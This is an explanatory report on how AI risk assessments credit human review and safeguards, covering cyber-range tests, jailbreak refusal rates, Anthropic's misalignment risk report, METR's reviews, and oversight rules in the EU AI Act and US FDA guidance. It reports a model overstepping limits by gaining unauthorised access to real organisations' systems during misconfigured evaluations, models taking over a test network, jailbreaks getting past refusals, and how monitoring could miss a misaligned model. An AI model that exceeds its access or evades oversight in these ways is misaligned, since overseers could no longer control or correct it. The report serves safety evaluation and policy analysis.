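| Review time, and who pays for it | 15 minutes per report, or 188 hours, paid for by the customer |
| Source of the catch rate | Measured in ordinary work, on errors this AI made |
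| Catch rate for each kind of error | In the reports they read, 60% of wrong figures and 20% of omissions |
| What counts as a catch | The analyst identifies the error; passing the report to a colleague does not count |
| Repairs | The analysts properly fixed 80% of the errors they caught |
| New errors from review | None in a sample of 200 correct reports |
| Errors after review | 71 |
| Break-even catch rate | To meet the limit of 50, the analysts would have to catch 63% of all errors; they caught 36% |
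| Changes that would require a new test | A new model version, a different kind of report or less time per report |

An evaluator who assumes a catch rate should say so next to the headline score, and should also give the break-even rate and the score without any credit for oversight. Evaluators should also report at least one case in which several assumptions are wrong together, such as a lower catch rate with more omissions and less time for review.

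The people who check an AI's output also need to know the assumptions behind its score. In advice published by the FAA (2022), a committee recommended giving airlines the assumptions behind safety assessments and using the airlines' feedback to test those assumptions. AI developers could do the same with their customers. If a hospital knows that a score is based on 15 minutes of review per record, it can tell the developer that its staff have only four.

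## What laws and developers' risk assessments credit today

The leading AI developers mostly test for dangerous abilities with safeguards off, then credit the safeguards when they decide whether to release a model. OpenAI used to combine the two steps by scoring each model's risk before and after safeguards. Under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from 2023, it could release a model if the second score was "medium" or lower. The 2025 version rates only what the model can do. A model rated "High" in an area such as cybersecurity needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" needs them during development too. In a separate report, staff describe the safeguards, how well they work, and the risk that remains after all protective measures.

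The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework works much the same way. If a model reaches a "critical capability level", the company prepares a safety case, a reasoned argument that its safeguards keep the risk acceptable. An internal governance body must accept the safety case before general release.

Anthropic publishes its judgements in regular risk reports. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it says it is standard practice to run cyber evaluations without the safeguards that its released models have.

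All three companies therefore look for evidence that safeguards work, but each decides how much evidence is enough and what to do if there is too little. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, criticised the third version of Anthropic's policy for abandoning commitments to slow down or stop if the company could not give enough assurance about risk. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

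### A hardened network with nobody watching it

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a test with safeguards off on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that these two OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had not planted a way in, and it told the models only to gain administrative control of the company's research systems. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the models did their own security research and devised new techniques.

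Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out a Critical rating for the model. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches that rating if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. Zero Energy tests the second ability fairly directly.

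However, the network lacked several protections that a real company might have:

| Protection | In the test |
|---|---|
| The models' own cyber safeguards | Off |
| Automated protection on each computer | On |
| A security team, or any human or AI response to an intrusion | None |
| Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects login secrets | Off, because it did not work well in the simulation |
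| Software updates | None from September 2026 or later |
| The network's outer boundary | A router error let the models reach protected services directly |

The missing security team is probably the most important gap. Earlier in 2026, AISI had acknowledged in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that its test networks lacked active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for setting off alerts. Zero Energy added automated protection but still had no defenders.

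Although both models scored perfectly, defenders could affect them very differently. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. If a security team had a 10% chance of noticing the intruder each hour, GPT-6.2 Astra would stay hidden for its whole run about 20% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra about 1% of the time. The real chance of detection would depend more on what the models did than on how long they took.

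Some evidence suggests that avoiding detection is a relative weakness. In Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded on 100% of the network attack challenges, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but on only 52% of the evasion challenges, up from 51%. Irregular also found that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Testers may well mean different things by "hardened", though, and Zero Energy had some of its protections switched off.

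Other gaps in the test could make the models look weaker than they are. Zorz notes that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human directing the attack could improve the results, and that AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. The test is therefore good evidence for a capability rating. It does not show how often an attack on a defended company would succeed, or how often a member of the public could get the released model to attempt one. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) cautions that the results do not reflect how the models perform with safeguards on.

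### What OpenAI's safeguards add

OpenAI bases its case for releasing Astra partly on how often the model refuses harmful requests. In tests using jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests for disallowed cyber assistance and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, so the share of requests not refused fell from 41% to 8.5%. Astra also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky.

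Multiplying this 8.5% by the 100% success rate on Zero Energy does not give the share of attempted attacks that would succeed, because the 8.5% is a rate per request and an attack on a network may involve hundreds of steps. If an attacker had to get 20 separate requests past the model, each with an 8.5% chance, the attack would almost never succeed. If one successful jailbreak were enough and the attacker could try ten different ones, the chance of success would be 59%. Both calculations assume that the attempts are independent, which they probably are not, and OpenAI may block an account after a few suspicious requests.

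In a more direct test, evaluators would turn the safeguards back on, ask skilled people to get around them, and count how many of their attacks on the network succeed. The evaluators could then add defenders and see how many of those attacks the defenders stop.

OpenAI checks that Astra still resists jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing. This protects against old weaknesses returning, but like planting known errors in a reviewer's work, it tests only for problems already known. OpenAI also uses internal and external testers to look for new jailbreaks. As further safeguards, it monitors complete records of the model's work, including its written reasoning, and requires an alignment evaluation before internal use.

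### Which layer carries the conclusion

A misaligned model pursues goals that its developer did not intend. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as "low". Its previous rating was "very low", as the outside commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes.

Anthropic makes separate arguments about what its models can do, whether they are misaligned, and whether safeguards would stop the harm if they were. It first claims that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harm without being detected. It then argues that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone undetected.

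Anthropic is less confident about some of its safeguards than others. It considers catastrophic harm from internal use "likely to be mitigated" if staff already know about the form of misalignment or if it appears only in certain contexts. It considers such harm only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated if the misalignment is unknown and affects everything a model does.

Anthropic's risk assessment also discusses reversible and irreversible threats separately. That distinction affects how much credit the company's monitoring deserves, because some of it is asynchronous, meaning that a system reviews records after the model has acted. This can help with a bad code change that engineers can undo, but it can't recover a copy of the model that has already left the company. Anthropic's blocking measures include code review, classifiers that stop certain actions, and sandboxes (isolated environments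 where a model can't reach other systems).

METR reviewed this argument in October 2026 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards or alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

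The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic checked it.

Anthropic and METR agree on the rating, so their disagreement about the reasons may seem academic. It becomes important when something changes. Suppose catastrophe requires a model that is capable of causing it, tries to, and gets past the safeguards. In the invented figures below, two models have the same overall risk for different reasons:

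| | Limited capability keeps risk low | Safeguards keep risk low |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model is capable of the harm | 2% | 80% |
| Chance that it tries, if capable | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that safeguards fail to stop it | 50% | 1.25% |
| Overall risk | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Risk if the chance of capability becomes 80% | 2% | 0.05% |
| Risk if safeguards turn out to fail half the time | 0.05% | 2% |

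If the risk is low because the model's capability is limited, releasing a more capable model can multiply the risk by 40 even though the safeguards are just as good. The developer should then watch most closely for growing abilities, and should not treat years without a catastrophe as evidence that its monitoring works. If the risk is low because of the safeguards, the developer should put most of its effort into testing them. The table probably makes the safeguards look more effective than they are, because a more capable model may also be better at evading them.

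Limited capability becomes a weaker reason to consider risk low with each new model. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) cited limited capabilities among its reasons for agreeing with Anthropic that risk was low. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risks were low, this time from models that speed up AI research. But METR thought the July models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for that danger.

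A low rating can also be right even when the evidence for it is poor. In *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that Anthropic's February 2026 report on the same danger did not adequately support its conclusion, which relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

### Safeguards that were not working

Developers, and anyone relying on their risk estimates, have credited safeguards with gaps they did not know about. Anthropic disclosed in August that a classifier, a program that detects dangerous requests, had a gap that no one at the company noticed for eleven months. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* adds that the company retroactively raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

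Tests with safeguards off also depend on a check to keep the model inside the test. In four of Anthropic's cyber evaluations, a misconfiguration connected Claude to the open internet, although its instructions described a simulation without internet access. Claude then gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

Anthropic found three of these incidents by having an AI agent search about 141,000 records of its models' work. The search missed a set of records in which Claude also had internet access. In August, staff gathering material for METR came across those records and found a fourth incident, from January. A check that finds an intrusion seven months later can help the victim repair its systems, but it should get no credit for prevention.

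Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found the four known incidents again but no others as serious. Finding all four is reassuring, but that result alone supports 95% confidence only that the catch rate is above about 47%. The four incidents also came from evaluations built by the same partner, so they may not show how well the search would find different kinds of incidents.

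### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require companies that sell "high-risk" AI systems in the European Union to meet duties on risk and human oversight. These systems include many of those used in hiring, marking exams and assessing credit. Article 9 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. The provider must then control the risks it cannot remove, and give users information and, where appropriate, training. The risk that remains after these measures must be acceptable.

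A provider can therefore count human oversight towards an acceptable result. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 4% of qualified applicants, and a recruiter reviews every rejection. If recruiters reverse 90% of the wrongful rejections, 0.4% of qualified applicants are still wrongly rejected, compared with 2.8% if they reverse only 30%. Article 9 sets no limit that would allow the first result and rule out the second, and it doesn't specify what share of errors recruiters must catch.

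Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, which the Act names explicitly. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

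These requirements are stricter than a rule that a human must be present. A recruiter with no power to reverse a rejection would not satisfy them. But most of them concern what a person can do, and a capable recruiter with a working override button can still approve nearly everything. Awareness of automation bias is also a modest requirement, since people can know about a bias without resisting it.

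Article 9 may require the provider to prove that oversight works, depending on how one reads it. It requires testing before sale, against measures and thresholds set in advance, to ensure that the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on human oversight in Article 14. On a strict reading, the provider has to show that people can oversee the system effectively, which would be hard to do without measuring how many of its errors they notice. On a looser reading, the provider could test only that the warnings appear and the stop button works. The strict reading fits the word "effectively" better, but the Act does not settle the matter, and technical standards or court decisions may have to.

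The Act goes further for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing, migration and border control. The Act requires this check but doesn't specify what share of errors it must catch. If two faces look very alike, both reviewers may well make the same mistake.

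The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### Human review as a way out of the rules

Human involvement can also take a system out of the high-risk category altogether. Article 6(3) exempts a system on the Act's list of high-risk uses if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing a decision. It has to meet at least one of four conditions:

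| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| It performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting incoming documents into categories |
| It improves the result of work that a person has already completed | Polishing the language of a finished document |
| It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review | Checking whether a teacher's marks depart from that teacher's usual pattern |
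| It does preparatory work for an assessment | Translating documents that a person will then assess |

The third condition depends explicitly on human review. Suppose the software flags 40 of a teacher's 200 marks as unusual. If the teacher rereads those 40 essays and decides their marks again, the software has only identified which essays to check. But if the teacher changes the marks to fit the usual pattern without rereading, the software has in effect marked the essays. The Act does not define "proper" review or require the provider to measure which of these happens.

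The fourth condition also relies on the person who makes the final assessment. A translation error that changes the meaning of an asylum seeker's statement could easily mislead an official who can't read the original. The provider would have to consider whether such errors pose a significant risk. If they did, it could not claim the exemption.

Providers decide whether they qualify for the exemption. They have to document their reasons before selling the system and show them to national authorities on request. A system that profiles people is always high-risk. But a provider that qualifies avoids the duties in Articles 9 and 14, including the testing that might have shown whether the human review works. The exemption makes sense for software that sorts files, but it is harder to defend when the main argument for low risk is that somebody will check the output.

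### Clinical software in the United States

US law has a similar exemption for some software that advises health professionals. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that meets the following conditions does not count as a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not review it before sale. It must not analyse medical images or signals from instruments. It must work with medical information and support health professionals' decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease. It must also enable them to "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that the developer does not intend them to rely primarily on it.

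For example, a program might recommend an antibiotic and show the guideline it used, the patient's test results and any missing information. A doctor could check the recommendation against these and disagree. A program that gave only the drug's name would not qualify.

In guidance revised in January 2026, the FDA says developers should tell the professional what the software is for and which patients it suits, and describe in plain language the data it needs, how it reaches recommendations and how they validated it. The FDA does not extend the exemption to software for urgent decisions, because a doctor may not have time to review the basis for the advice. This resembles the nuclear industry's comparison of the time available with the time required, but the FDA's guidance does not include timed tests.

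The 2026 revision also relaxed the FDA's position on software that gives a single recommendation. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA had warned that people may be more prone to automation bias when software gives one answer instead of a list of options. It no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that gives one recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, as long as the software meets the other conditions. Developers therefore don't have to pad a list with bad options, but the doctor has to notice unaided when the software has wrongly ruled out an alternative.

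The exemption requires only that a professional can check the recommendation. Developers do not have to show that professionals open the explanation or notice when the advice is wrong. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment with skin disease questions, physicians corrected only about a third of the AI's wrong answers, even though they could read its sources.

The FDA can bring exempt software back under regulation if it finds that serious harm to patients is reasonably likely. It must consider how severe the harm would be if the software failed, and whether professionals have a reasonable opportunity to review the basis for the software's advice. But because developers don't have to measure how often professionals catch errors, the FDA may have little evidence of a problem until patients have been harmed.
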